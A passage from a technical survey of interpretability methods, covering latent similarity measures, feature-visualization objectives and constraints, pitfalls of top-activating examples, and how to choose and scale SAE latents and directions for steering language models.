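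A statistically significant reading doesn't show that a direction affects the model's behaviour; that takes a causal test. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a direction with a probe score of 0.632 clearly beat shuffled labels, yet editing it didn't change the model's behaviour at all. Neither did editing one with a score of 0.710. Editing a direction with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate at which the model flipped its answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a cutoff score above which editing can be expected to work.

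### When two latents count as the same feature

The same distinctions matter for comparing latents, for instance to check whether two SAEs have learned the same baseball feature. Suvorikova and colleagues define three similarities between latents j and k. With decoder vectors of length one, they are

decoder similarity = dⱼ·dₖ

activation similarity = mean(hⱼhₖ) / √(mean(hⱼ²) × mean(hₖ²))

causal similarity = mean(eⱼ·eₖ) / √(mean(‖eⱼ‖²) × mean(‖eₖ‖²))

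Here h is a latent's activation, e is the change in the output after removing the latent's contribution, and the means are over inputs. All three are cosines. They compare the directions in which the latents write, the inputs on which they are active, and the changes they make to the output.

Decoder and activation similarity can be completely independent, even in an SAE that reconstructs every representation perfectly. The proof needs only two small examples:

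- **Same direction, never active together.** Suppose every representation is x = z·g, where g is a fixed direction of length one and z is a positive amount. Both latents have the decoder vector g. Latent j has activation z when z is at most 2 and is otherwise zero, while latent k has activation z only when z is above 2. Exactly one is active on each input and it rebuilds x exactly. Their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0.
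- **Perpendicular directions, always active together.** Suppose x = z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular and have length one. Latent j writes along g₁, latent k writes along g₂, and both have activation z. They also rebuild x exactly, with a decoder similarity of 0 and an activation similarity of 1.

Training may not produce latents like those in these examples. If z can take any positive value, a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder can't produce the pair that is never active together, because a score that equals z when z is below 2 keeps rising when z is above 2, so that latent stays active. An L1 penalty would also favor replacing the perpendicular pair with one latent along g₁ + g₂, because its activation of 1.41z is smaller than the pair's total of 2z. Less extreme versions are realistic, however. For example, an SAE that splits a feature between contexts can learn latents with similar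 directions that are rarely active together.

Causal similarity has a simple form when the output is linear, F(x) = Jx + constant, where J is a fixed matrix. Removing latent j then changes the output by −hⱼJdⱼ, so the product of two latents' effects on one input is

eⱼ·eₖ = hⱼhₖ × (Jdⱼ·Jdₖ)

The second factor is the same for every input, so it comes out of the mean. Dividing by the sizes of the effects gives

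causal similarity = activation similarity × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

The cosine compares the changes in the output that the decoder vectors cause, so it can differ greatly from the decoder similarity. The baseball and cricket directions have a decoder similarity of 0.6, but if the output is the first entry of x, both raise it and the cosine is 1. The directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), scaled to length one, have a decoder similarity of 0.98, but if the output is the second entry of x, one raises it and the other lowers it by the same amount, so the cosine is −1.

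Since a cosine is never larger than 1, the size of the causal similarity can't exceed the activation similarity. Two latents that are never active together therefore have a causal similarity of 0, even if they would affect the output identically. This makes causal similarity a poor test of whether two latents have the same function in different contexts. Comparing Jdⱼ with Jdₖ directly is a better test.

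The formula is an approximation when the output is curved. Suvorikova and colleagues bound the error using the largest curvature anywhere between the original and the edited representation, because the curvature at the starting point isn't enough. For example, if F(z) = z + Kz³ and an edit moves z from 0 to −1, the slope at 0 is 1 and the curvature is 0, so using only these values gives a change of −1. The actual change is −1 − K.

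The experiments use only activation similarity, so they don't show how often causal similarity differs from the other two in trained SAEs. For each of four small language models, SAEs were trained with only the random starting weights changed, and each latent was matched to latents in another SAE that were active on the same tokens. Each latent was weighted by its share of the total squared activation, and that weight could be divided among several partners.

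In one pair of SAEs, two latents responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". On documents about families, the method assigned 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this accounted for only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. The first was therefore almost entirely contained in the second, but not the reverse, which a yes-or-no match would not have shown.

Weakly active latents also matched less well between training runs. In SAEs with 3,072 or 6,144 latents, the least active group accounted for about 10% of the total squared activation but 28–40% of the mismatch. The most active group accounted for about 50% of the activation but only 16–29% of the mismatch. A reading from a rarely or weakly active latent is thus more likely to depend on which training run produced the SAE.

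## Choosing the measure for feature visualization

*Feature visualization* means showing people inputs that strongly activate a feature, so that they can work out what it represents. Researchers either search a dataset for the images or texts that score highest on a measure of activation, or create an input by *optimization*, changing it step by step to raise its score. Different measures can lead them to different inputs.

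Dataset examples are realistic, but they contain whatever often occurs alongside the feature. If most birds in a dataset stand on grass, the top images for a beak feature will show a lot of grass. An optimizer adds grass only if that raises the score, so it can help separate what causes the activation from what accompanies it. But *Feature Visualization* warns that an unconstrained optimizer produces noise and fine patterns that activate a neuron strongly and don't occur in real images. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as penalizing fine-grained noise, or shifting and rotating the image slightly at each step.

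### Three objectives for optimization

For a single neuron, the usual objective is the neuron's own activation, which *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses. For a feature direction d, the optimizer can maximize either the dot product x·d or the cosine similarity between x and d.

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, combined the two. They wanted a map of everything one layer of GoogLeNet represents. They took a representation from one random patch in each of a million images, arranged these on a two-dimensional map so that similar ones were close together, and divided the map into a grid. They then averaged the representations in each cell and optimized a picture for each average. Their objective was

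(x·d)^(n+1) / (‖x‖ ‖d‖)^n = (x·d) × cos(x, d)^n

if d has length one. An n of 0 gives the plain dot product, and a larger n gives the angle more weight.

Suppose the optimizer has to choose between three images, which we can call crowded, clear and faint:

| Image | Dot product | Norm of x | Cosine | Combined, n = 1 | Combined, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 10 | 50 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.016 |
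| Clear | 6 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 2.46 |
| Faint | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.059 |

The dot product is highest for the crowded image. Only 4% of that image's squared length lies along d (0.2² = 0.04), so most of what it shows probably has little to do with the feature. Cosine similarity is highest for the faint image, which points in nearly the right direction but hardly activates the layer. The combined objective is highest for the clear image. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) give the same two failures as their reason for using the combined objective.

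### Setting the exponent

Published exponents vary. *CRAFT* (2022), a method for finding concepts in image classifiers, uses 1, and *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2020) uses 2. *Simple Activation Atlas*, a code notebook that reproduces the atlas, and *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models* (Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) both use 4.

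The choice may not matter much. In the example above, the clear image wins for any n from about 0.4 to 35. There is also some indirect support for the usual range. When the dot product is positive, the combined objective ranks inputs in the same order as

‖x‖^(1/(n+1)) × cos(x, d)

Naihin and Stambler trained this form of score in their sparse autoencoders. Their learned exponent of 0.26 on the norm corresponds to an n of about 2.8, which is within the range vision researchers had been using. The match could be a coincidence, since they used a language model and optimized reconstruction rather than pictures.

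Whether n is odd or even matters more than it might seem. If n is 1, the numerator is a square, so an image with a dot product of −6 and a norm of 7.5 also scores 4.8. An optimizer that starts from noise with a negative dot product could then produce a picture of the opposite direction. An even n keeps the sign. There are other ways to avoid the problem:

- *CRAFT* builds its concepts from non-negative numbers, so the dot product can't be negative.
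- The notebook replaces any value of its cosine term below 0.1 with 0.1, so a negative dot product always gives a negative score.

The original evidence for the combined objective is how the visualizations looked to Carter and colleagues. They wrote that they found the objective helpful, but reported no user study or metric comparing it with the dot product.

It is easier to justify when the angle itself is being studied. Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle studied which pairs of GoogLeNet neurons could be active together. For each pair, they optimized one image for each of 60 ratios between the two activations. Cosine similarity alone could have been high even with both neurons almost inactive. In one pair that was rarely active together in real photographs, the neurons responded to stripes at opposite orientations, and it was hard to optimize an image that activated both. For another pair that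 was rarely active together, optimization did produce such an image. Dataset examples alone would not have revealed this difference.

### Whitening the target

Visualization researchers use "whitening" for two different things. *Feature Visualization* whitens the *image*. It describes the image as a sum of waves, scales the waves to have equal energy, and removes correlations between colours. This changes the optimizer's path, and so which local optimum it reaches, but it doesn't change which images are optima.

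Carter and colleagues whitened the *representations*, which changes the objective itself. Again judging by eye, they reported that this can improve the pictures, but wrote that they "don't yet fully understand this phenomenon."

The notebook suggests a partial explanation. It computes the average product of every pair of entries in x, puts these averages in a matrix, and multiplies the target d by the inverse of that matrix. Haufe and colleagues turn a feature direction into a reading direction in the same way, except that they subtract the mean first. The optimizer therefore puts less weight on what is common in the layer and more on what distinguishes the target.

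For example, suppose the two entries of x are uncorrelated and have average squares of 100 and 1. Whitening turns the target (10, 1) into (0.1, 1). The optimizer then mostly raises the second entry, whereas before it mostly raised the first, which is large for most images anyway.

The notebook whitens only the target, though, and still divides by the ordinary norm of x. A representation that points along the original target, (10, 1), has a cosine of only 0.2 with the whitened target. The resulting picture exaggerates what is distinctive about the target and may not show what a typical input looks like. Like other uses of whitening, this can also exaggerate noise.

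### Constraining the picture instead

Changing the constraints on the image has produced some of the largest measured improvements. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced *magnitude-constrained optimization*, or MACO. An image can be described as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). The older Fourier method optimizes both, and on newer networks it puts far too much energy into fine detail. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over natural images and optimizes only the phases.

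The "magnitude" in MACO's name refers to the magnitude of the waves that make up the image, not to the norm of x, so someone using MACO still has to choose between the dot product, the cosine and the combined objective. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, for instance, used MACO's way of describing images with the combined objective.

Unlike the atlas, MACO has been tested with both metrics and a user study. Fel and colleagues made pictures for 500 classes and checked whether other networks recognized them. VGG16 recognized 90% of the MACO pictures made from a ResNetV2 network, compared with 20% of the Fourier ones. In the user study, 174 people saw two copies of a photo with different parts covered and guessed which copy would activate a network unit more strongly. People who had seen MACO pictures did significantly better than people who had seen Fourier pictures, and the Fourier pictures were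 not significantly better than no pictures.

These tests used only class outputs, such as "peacock", whose meaning is already known. So they are weaker evidence that MACO helps people interpret hidden features, which is harder and more useful.

Fel and colleagues also showed that a higher score can mean a worse picture. Removing the random crops, noise and transparency mask from MACO raised the average class score from 5.12 to 11.7, but it also raised FID, a standard measure of how far the pictures are from real photographs, from 211 to 325.

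Instead of maximizing activation, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a picture until its activations in several layers are distributed like those of real images that represent the target. For a hidden neuron, these images are patches that activate it strongly. Matching the distributions discourages repeated patterns, since a picture covered in eyes would have too many high activations for "eye". For hidden neurons, the method also multiplies each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the target neuron. A grass feature may be active in every picture of a beak, but it gets little weight if the beak neuron doesn't depend on it.

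The *VITAL* supplement compares the methods on 90 hidden neurons in a ResNet50, using the 50 real images that activated each neuron most as a reference. An AUC of 0.5 would mean the generated pictures activated the neurons about as strongly as these images. *VITAL* scored 0.56, the Fourier method 0.31 and MACO 0.26. So the Fourier method and MACO, which are designed to maximize activation, usually produced pictures that activated the neurons less than the best real images did, which shows that an optimized picture doesn't necessarily cause extreme activation. The comparison favours *VITAL*, which builds its pictures from strongly activating real patches.

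Görgün and colleagues report that people in user studies found *VITAL*'s pictures easier to understand, but had low confidence in some of its pictures of hidden neurons. Metrics and human impressions can disagree. The researchers found MACO's high-resolution pictures easier to read than its low-resolution ones, but ResNet50 correctly classified only 2.1% of the high-resolution pictures and 29.4% of the low-resolution ones.

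### Creating text instead of images

Text is harder to optimize because an optimizer can't change a word by a tiny amount. It has to swap whole tokens, and the gradient gives only a rough guess at which swap will help. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, developed a method for this and tested it on SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B. It works in three steps:

1. Build several groups of short prompts by adding likely words and keeping the prompts that activate the latent most.
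2. Replace words in each prompt, using either the gradient or the model's own predictions to choose candidates.
3. Keep the best prompts in each group, so that one early success doesn't crowd out different ones.

The groups matter because the search often gets stuck, and prompts optimized in parallel can end up with very different scores. The starting step also inserts words in the middle of a prompt. The method scores the latent at the last token, so if a latent responded only to "foo", a search that could only add words at the end might settle on "foo foo foo" and never improve the context before those words.

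Cardoso and colleagues found that *ADAPT* beat three earlier methods across layers and types of latent. Their metrics compare each prompt's activation with the latent's activations on a dataset, which tests whether the search finds strong activations but not whether the prompts help anyone understand the latent.

SAE activations are also hard to optimize because, on any text where a latent is inactive, its activation and gradient are both zero, so the optimizer has no direction to follow. The pre-activation is a better objective until the latent becomes active. Optimizing text also involves a trade-off between activation and fluency, much like the one between score and realism in images. A strange string of words may activate a latent more than any normal sentence but be harder to interpret.

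### Ranking dataset examples

With dataset examples, the measure determines which inputs reach the top of the list:

| Ranking by | What can reach the top misleadingly | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | Inputs with long representations or strong overlapping features | See whether unrelated directions have the same top examples |
| Cosine similarity | Inputs where almost nothing is active | Set a minimum norm |
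| SAE activation | A narrow subset of the feature, if more specific latents have absorbed the rest | Look at labelled examples where the latent is zero |
| Causal effect | Inputs where the output is unusually sensitive, even if the feature is weak | Repeat with another output |

Length is a particular concern for the dot product and for standard SAE scores, since some latents respond mainly to long representations. The combined objective also works for ranking. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues used it with an exponent of 2 to choose images for a test with human participants. They required the distractor images to have long representations too, because otherwise participants might have found the right image just by picking the one with an obvious object in it.

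Ranking by effect can show which features matter for a particular output. Carter and colleagues used gradients to estimate each representation's effect on the class scores, then selected the parts of their activation atlas that supported each class. In a middle layer, the parts supporting "fireboat" showed windows, cranes and water. The window region supported "streetcar" more strongly, so a list of the strongest activations for "streetcar" would not have shown that windows also support "fireboat".

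This selection also led to testable predictions. The atlas suggested that GoogLeNet used the same detector for a baseball's red stitching and a shark's teeth and pink mouth. Adding a small baseball to a photo of a grey whale made the network classify it as a "great white shark". Across ten such patches, each tested on 1,000 images, about two in five images switched to the intended class. The researchers picked the patches by hand and tested only one network, but these results are much stronger evidence than the appearance of the pictures.

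However, ranking inputs by effect can select the same ones for many features. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues took 20 neurons from each GoogLeNet layer and ranked images by how much the previous layer pushed each neuron, counting pushes both up and down. In deep layers, many neurons shared top images, and some images were in the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 neurons. Ranking by activation gave almost entirely different images for each neuron. The researchers suspect that the shared images contain features in superposition, which affect many neurons through interference, and that the pushes up and down largely cancel.

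### Why the top examples can mislead

Even with a good measure, the highest-scoring inputs may be unlike most of the inputs that activate the feature. Suppose a latent activates at 10 on 100 tokens about baseball and at 1 on 9,900 tokens about other sports. The top 20 examples are all about baseball, but 99% of the tokens that activate the latent are about other sports.

"Baseball" may still be a good description. Those 100 tokens account for half of the latent's total squared activation, which is a reasonable measure of how much the latent contributes to representations. The weak activations could also be interference that has no effect on later layers. A researcher can test this by removing the latent only where it is weakly active and checking whether the output changes.

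Optimization has the same problem in a more extreme form, since it usually produces a single high-scoring image. In *Feature Visualization*, one neuron's optimized image suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then optimized several images at once, adding a reward for differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and their common element was fur. Dataset examples broadly confirmed this, and included a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. The reward can also add irrelevant details, so these images still need to be checked against real ones.

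A direction's highest-scoring images also give people little idea of what its lowest-scoring images look like. In the test by Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 48 people saw six of the highest-scoring images for a direction in GoogLeNet. They were good at picking out another high-scoring image at every layer tested, but they were much worse at picking the lowest-scoring image in the middle and late layers than in the first layer, where that image often showed the same pattern with the colours reversed.

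Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) described a more troubling version of the problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the language model BERT. A neuron's top sentences could share an obvious theme in one dataset, which made the neuron look like a detector for that theme, but share a quite different theme in another dataset. Combinations of neurons produced the same illusion.

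They traced this partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. The geometry of BERT's representations also contributes. Sentences with similar meanings tend to be close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction may come from one small region and share a theme. A coherent list of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents the theme, and switching from the dot product to the cosine doesn't solve the problem. Checking the top examples in several datasets is a better test.

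More recent work also tests explanations on weaker activations. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) used a language model to rate how well texts at different activation levels matched the proposed meanings of several SAE latents. Texts with strong activations usually matched well, but weak activations were less specific to the proposed meaning. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) found that explanations written only from the most strongly activating examples tend to be too narrow to cover weaker activations. Explanations written from examples across the whole range are broader, but sometimes less precise for the strongest activations.

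A practical way to do this is to divide the activation range into equal intervals and sample a few inputs from each, along with some on which the feature is inactive. A person or language model writes an explanation from half of the samples, and another uses it to predict the activations on the other half. Reporting accuracy for each interval shows at which activation levels the explanation fails. This test can still miss texts that should activate the feature but don't, so it needs a sensitivity test alongside it.

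## Choosing the measure for steering

*Steering* means changing a representation along a feature direction while a model runs, to change what the model writes. For example, a researcher might push every token's representation along the baseball direction to make the model mention baseball in its answers. Measures of activation can help the researcher choose a direction and decide how far to push along it. Studies differ on whether the directions that detect a feature best also steer best.

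### Adding and clamping

Two operations are common:

| Operation | Edited representation |
|---|---|
| Add α units of a direction | x + αd |
| Clamp a latent to the value c | x + (c − h)d |

Here d has length one and h is the latent's activation on the current token. To clamp a latent, a researcher runs the SAE, replaces h with c, decodes the result and adds back the part of x that the SAE did not reconstruct. This changes x only through that one latent, which gives the formula in the table. Adding works with any direction, but clamping also requires a measure of how active the feature already is.

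Adding and clamping have the same effect when the latent is inactive. With α and c both set to 5, each adds 5 units. But if the latent's activation is already 8, adding raises it to 13, while clamping lowers it to 5. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses addition to avoid such sign flips, where one setting amplifies a feature in some contexts and suppresses it in others. Clamping, however, keeps the latent's activation from rising above c once the model has started to write about baseball. It also depends on the latent's activation h, which can be wrong. If a more specific latent has absorbed the feature, h is zero and clamping adds the full 5 units to a feature that is already present.

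Clamped values can be far outside a latent's usual range. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, recount an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. When asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model normally answered "Walk." With a "transit infrastructure" latent clamped to five times its highest recorded activation, it answered "Walk across the bridge." When Ronge and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 with open SAEs, the results were sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context.

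### Units of strength

A strength of 10 means little without a unit, and researchers use several:

- **A fixed length.** Duan adds 1 unit of the decoder vector in every model.
- **The feature's highest observed activation.** Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, multiply this by a number they call the steering factor.
- **The highest activation of any latent on the current prompt.** Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use this unit.
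- **The norm of the representations at that layer.** Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, describe this as the scale for their coefficients.

A fixed length has unequal effects because representations differ in length. As in the earlier example, 10 units at right angles turn a vector of norm 100 by only 6 degrees but one of norm 20 by 27. After the usual rescaling, the signal that the next sublayer receives depends on the cosine similarity with d:

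cosine after adding = α / √(‖x‖² + α²)

This gives 0.10 for the long vector and 0.45 for the short one, so the next sublayer receives a signal about 4.5 times as strong from the short one. Turning the long vector by 27 degrees as well would require adding 50 units. Making α proportional to each token's norm turns every perpendicular vector by the same angle.

The same rescaling shrinks everything else in the representation by a factor of ‖x‖ / √(‖x‖² + α²). The other features keep 71% of their strength if α equals ‖x‖, but only 32% if α is three times ‖x‖. This is probably one reason that strong steering makes models ignore their instructions. With every method Wu and colleagues tested, answers followed the instructions less well as the steering factor rose.

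The highest observed activation is a natural unit of steering strength for an SAE latent, which is usually zero when its feature is absent. It is less suitable for a raw projection, which can be well above zero on ordinary text. Suppose the baseball projection averages 14 on ordinary articles and its highest value in the dataset is 24. A steering factor of 1 then adds 24 units, although the strongest baseball text is only 10 units above the average ordinary article. Comparing the two methods at equal factors would therefore be unfair, because the same factor represents different strengths. Tuning the factor separately for each method removes most of this problem.

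### A test of both detection and steering

AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests whether methods can both detect a concept and steer a model towards it. It covers two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts come from descriptions of SAE latents on Neuronpedia, a public website. A language model wrote most of these descriptions after seeing texts that activated each latent.

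For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples by answering ordinary instructions in a way that included the concept. The negative examples were the Gemma model's own answers to other instructions. Wu and colleagues trained the supervised methods on 144 examples, half of them positive, and tested detection on about 72 more. The test examples included hard negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

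To test steering, Wu and colleagues sampled 10 instructions for each concept and generated answers at 14 steering factors. A language model gave each answer three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1, for example, give 1.5. Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions to choose the best factor for each concept and reported the score on the other half.

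These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE latent whose description supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues, trains a single direction for both detection and steering. For prompting, a language model was used in both tests. In the detection test, it judged whether the concept was present. In the steering test, it wrote an instruction to include the concept.

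A method that detects concepts well does not always steer well. Probes and differences in means were equally good detectors, but differences in means scored more than twice as high at steering. For SAEs, Wu and colleagues searched all the latents for the one that best separated the training examples of each concept. This raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse.

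The absolute steering scores are low. If every successful answer scored 1.5, an average of 0.165 would mean that only 11% of answers succeeded. The low score for SAEs is partly due to bad descriptions. Each concept was supposed to describe one latent, but the latents detected their concepts with an AUROC of only 0.695. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions tend to focus on particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

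A classifier that only counted words reached a detection score of 0.914, so most of the task is possible without looking inside the model, and small differences between the best methods mean little. It is also unclear how Wu and colleagues combined token scores into a score for each text, because they describe using the maximum in their account of the method but the mean in their account of the results. The choice could matter for SAEs, since a mean dilutes brief activations. It doesn't affect the steering scores directly, but it could affect the unit of strength if they also used it there.

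Most of the AxBench results come from adding a vector to the representation. Clamping SAE latents scored 0.088, about half the score for adding. This is surprising because the two operations are identical wherever the latent is inactive, as it should be in most answers unrelated to the concept. Clamping can lower an activation instead of raising it, but this doesn't explain the gap, because a version that could only raise the activation scored 0.090.

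One possible explanation is that the published formula for clamping subtracts the latent's pre-activation instead of its activation. If the code does the same, clamping a latent to 5 when its pre-activation is −20 adds 25 units instead of 5. This might also help explain why weak and strong clamps affected the models similarly. The formula may only be shorthand, but because that is uncertain, the result is weak evidence that clamping is a worse operation.

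### Why a good detector can steer badly

Probes learn reading directions, which cancel interference but can be wrong for editing. In the earlier baseball and cricket example, adding 5 times the unit-length reading direction (0.8, −0.6) adds 6.25 units of baseball and removes 3.75 units of cricket. If the text contains no cricket, the result is a negative amount of cricket, which the model may never produce by itself. The probe's score goes up a lot, but later layers receive a change in cricket as well as the extra baseball.

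This explanation fits the AxBench results for probes, but probes don't always steer worse. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compared the two kinds of direction on knowledge conflicts, sentiment and detoxification. In Llama 2 7B, the probe direction had a higher success rate on all three tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, it was better for sentiment (44.8% against 42.5%) but worse for knowledge conflicts (42.4% against 60.3%) and detoxification (63.5% against 70.8%). Mixed results are not surprising, because how far a probe's direction differs from the feature direction depends on the data and on regularization.

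The correction also can't explain why SAEs steered badly in AxBench, since Wu and colleagues detected concepts with a latent's encoder vector and steered with its decoder vector. A latent can have a suitable decoder vector and still represent something that later layers don't use to choose words.

The results for ReFT-r1 show that one direction can be good for both detecting a concept and steering toward it. During training, the method scores each token by the dot product of its representation with the direction, averages the highest scores, and adds the direction, multiplied by that average, to every token's representation. It then adjusts the direction to make the model more likely to write the example answers containing the concept. The direction therefore has to affect the output, which isn't required when training a probe or computing a difference in means.

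### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues argue that SAE steering fails mainly because researchers choose latents by the texts that activate them. They give each latent one score for its role in recognizing input and another for its role in producing output. Both scores use the 20 tokens whose logits the latent's decoder vector directly raises most.

The *input score* compares those tokens with the ones that activate the latent. Arad and colleagues take up to 100 sentences in which the latent is strongly active and find the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the share of these top tokens that are among the 20.

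The *output score* is a causal effect. They give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", amplify the latent strongly and look at the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens. With r as that token's rank, V as the size of the vocabulary and p as the token's probability, they compute

P = (1 − r/V) × p

The output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without amplification. When the token is likely, its rank hardly affects P. Even a rank of 100 in a vocabulary of 256,000 changes P by only 0.04%, so the score is close to the increase in the token's probability. It needs no labelled texts and takes about one run of the model per latent.

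Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random latents in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few latents scored highly on both.

For example, a latent in layer 8 was active on words such as "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. Steering with it did little at moderate strength, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 that promoted "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When steered with it at the right strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

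Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.01 removed about 60% of them and raised the average number of promoted tokens in each generated text by around 0.4, from 0.5–0.6. Removing the same number at random made no significant difference. This test is somewhat circular, because it counts the same 20 tokens that define the output score. The test on AxBench concepts is more independent, since a language model judges the answers:

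| Latents kept, by output score | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| At least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| At least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The strictest filter raised Arad and colleagues' score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31, compared with their own unfiltered baseline. They report an improvement of two to three times because they compare their filtered latents with the scores that Wu and colleagues reported, 0.191 and 0.140. Their own unfiltered scores were already much higher than those, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the judge is inconsistent.

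The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed, and a researcher who needs one of those concepts still has no working latent for it. The other methods in AxBench had to steer towards all 500 concepts in a layer. The filtered SAE score of 0.470, against 0.401 for ReFT-r1, therefore shows that researchers can use the output score to find some latents that work, not that SAEs are better.

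### Success from activation patterns

Jørgensen and Hansen got good steering from latents they chose mainly by activation. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and post, they computed the share of tokens on which the latent was active, and predicted a tag whenever this share exceeded a cutoff. They looked for pairs of latents and tags that matched well.

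Their matching score, a version of the F1 score, combines the share of tagged posts that the latent finds with the share of its detections that are correct. They calculated it as if only one post in 1,000 had the tag, which heavily penalizes false alarms. A latent that finds 60% of baseball posts would score 0.46 if it wrongly flagged 0.1% of other posts, but only 0.10 if it flagged 1%. They ignored rare tags, removed latents with output scores below 0.001 and kept the 50 best pairs.

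They steered Gemma 2 9B by clamping each latent on all tokens, and tuned the clamped value separately for each pair. For several forums, the AxBench scores were close to the LoRA baseline but below prompting. The method also worked at layer 17, which they had not used for tuning. Removing the output score from selection reduced performance only modestly.

Better labels explain some of the improvement. "Baseball" is an easier instruction to follow than many Neuronpedia descriptions, and prompting also improved with the new labels. But the selected latents steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia descriptions and without the output score. So selecting by activation patterns seems to have found better latents.

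Jørgensen and Hansen also point to tuning as a difference, since they understood AxBench to use one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the best factor for each concept. Tuning is unlikely to be the main explanation anyway, because 100 random latents with Neuronpedia labels performed about as badly in Jørgensen and Hansen's setup as latents had in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen also got good results with clamping, which is another reason to doubt that clamping itself caused its low score in AxBench.

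### Predicting which latents will steer

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents steer better, as we would expect if activation patterns were a reliable guide to steering. The study used 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five designs and six sparsity levels. It measured interpretability by asking a language model to describe latents and predict which texts would activate them, and measured steering with AxBench.

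The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, so, ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and close to zero or negative among the least sparse. These figures compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the more interpretable latents within an SAE steer better.

Wang and colleagues also propose choosing latents by how much amplifying them changes the probability of the model's most likely next token. They measure the change in the negative logarithm of that probability. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the negative logarithm falls from 1.61 to 0.22, a change of −1.39. Latents that cause large changes in either direction qualify. Unlike the output score, this measure doesn't depend on a list of tokens that the latent should promote.

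| Latents used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report a 52.52% improvement over the output score, which is the average gap between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. Comparing the scores in the table directly gives improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. Even these may be too high, because the researchers ranked latents by the change in confidence, tested several groups for steering and kept the best group for each SAE.

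Among the latents chosen this way, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero. Interpretability may therefore help mainly by making an SAE more likely to have some latents that affect the output, and it adds little once a researcher has selected those latents by their effects.

Both selection scores require running the model with each latent amplified. Khan and colleagues looked for a predictor in the SAE's weights that takes less compute. They measured how crowded each decoder vector's surroundings were by its average cosine similarity with its 50 nearest neighbours. They then found the smallest steering coefficient that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts.

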